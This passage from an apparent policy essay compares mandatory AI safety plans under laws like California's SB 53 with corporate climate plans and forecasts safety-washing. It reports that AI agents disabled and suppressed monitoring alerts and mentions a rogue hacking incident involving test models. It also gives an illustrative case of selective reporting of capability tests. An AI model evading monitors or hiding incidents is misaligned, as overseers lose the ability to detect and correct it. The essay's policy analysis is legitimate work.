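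Few plans will meet every criterion, but this would be poor evidence of safety-washing, because even good plans rarely pass every item on a long checklist. A better test is whether average scores rise once plans become compulsory. If most plans still scored near 18% in 2029, far below the 54% a company could reach by copying existing best practice, the laws would have done little to improve them.

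By the summer of 2026, developers had weakened several commitments, and the plans of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind took competitors' conduct into account. The Hugging Face attack may have changed developers' incentives. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that expects to behave more cautiously has good reason to want its rivals bound by the same rules. The prediction would be wrong if most changes to compulsory plans made them stricter.

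Courts have found it hard to judge the substance of climate plans, partly because they had no standard to apply to a single company. LSE's *How states can overcome the challenges in regulating corporate climate transition plans* describes a Dutch case against Shell. In 2024 the appeal court accepted that the world must cut its net emissions by 45% between 2019 and 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, but held that it could not turn this global target into a duty for one company or sector. A court deciding how much risk an AI developer may take would have even less guidance, because there is no agreed global limit on AI risk.

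California's case against OpenAI could still prove this prediction wrong. Besides alleging deception, the state argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance by failing to secure its tests, a claim about the company's conduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If the state won on the nuisance claim first, enforcement would have reached the substance of safety work sooner than it did for climate plans. These court-ordered changes would probably matter more than the civil penalty the state seeks, which is only $2,500 per violation. The state would have to prove 400 violations to match the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one.

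The prediction about outside checks is the least certain, because the climate studies do not compare audited plans with similar plans that companies only published. How much an audit can establish also depends heavily on the auditor's access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims using secure access to non-public information, so that companies are not "grading their own homework". An auditor with this access could check whether OpenAI had assigned the missing risk tiers, but an assurer who checked only that the published plan was accurately described could not.

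Illinois will require audits from 2028, but researchers will struggle to isolate the audits' effect. The same few developers will be subject to several states' laws, so researchers will have no obvious comparison group of similar companies without audits. They would have to compare plans from before and after 2028, and other changes over that period could also explain any differences.

### Differences that change the forecast

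Only about a dozen developers build the most advanced AI models, far fewer than the number of companies that write climate plans, so they are less likely to ignore the law as companies did in France. With 20 inspectors, a regulator would have one for every 100 companies if a law covered 2,000, but more than one for each developer if it covered 12. However, a single bad plan also matters more. If each of the 12 developers had a 90% chance of writing an adequate plan, independently of the others, the chance of all 12 doing so would be 28%. The average score could be high even if the developer most likely to cause a disaster had a bad plan.

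AI safety has no measure like tonnes of carbon dioxide, which makes safety-washing more likely. Regulators could still measure some parts of the work, such as whether a developer tested each model before release or how quickly it noticed an escape. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. A regulator could compare detection times across developers, although fast detection would not prove that a model was safe.

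AI systems can also interfere with the evidence, whereas a cement kiln can't switch off its own emissions meter. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint refers to an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer could therefore underreport incidents in good faith because its agents had hidden some of them.

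Tying commitments to a model's capabilities instead of a date brings hard decisions forward, so developers are less likely to postpone them as companies have in their climate plans. But the developer usually runs the tests that determine whether a commitment applies, which makes safety-washing more likely unless outsiders can repeat the tests. Suppose a plan requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 46% with basic tools and 58% with better tools and more time (invented figures). A developer that reports only the first result can release the model without the stronger safeguards and still comply with its plan.

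Severe AI risks may also appear within months, so bad plans are more likely to be exposed while the managers who wrote them are still in charge. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack, whereas researchers had to wait years to learn whether companies had met their 2020 climate targets. But exposure may come too late to prevent harm. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the complaint, and SB 53 requires developers to review their plans only once a year. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate practitioner, similarly argues that people working on AI safety may have less time to learn from mistakes.

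Together, these differences make open non-compliance less likely than it was with climate plans, but make developers more likely to publish polished plans whose most important claims outsiders can't check.

### The case against the pessimistic reading

The climate record includes laws that changed conduct. British companies cut emissions after they had to publish them, and American factories reduced toxic releases after state laws required them to write plans. The American laws are particularly relevant because, like SB 53, they required plans but let companies set their own goals. One objection is that the factories knew how to reduce their releases and sometimes saved money by doing so. Some AI safeguards also bring commercial benefits, since a developer that protects its models from theft also protects its investment. But a duty to plan gives a developer less reason to delay a profitable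 model than to adopt safeguards like these.

Low scores are also weaker evidence of insincerity than they appear. The checklists are long, the standards are high, and a score alone can't show whether a developer was careless or nobody yet knows how to meet the criterion.

AI developers have sometimes made commercial sacrifices. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and gave up a planned release after tests went badly. OpenAI had other reasons to do this after the Hugging Face attack, but climate plans would look more credible if more companies had shelved profitable projects after bad news.

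A law can be useful even if the first plans are poor. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the claims. A vague plan can then help regulators identify what to require next. That benefit depends on the verification happening, and according to the paper, California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI models and ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

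Compulsory plans also have legal force that voluntary ones lacked. When xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without the test results it had promised, SB 53 had not yet taken effect. A developer that broke a similar promise now could face a fine, though a small one for a leading developer. The breach would also give the attorney general a reason to ask what happened, and the developer's answer may reveal more than its published plan.
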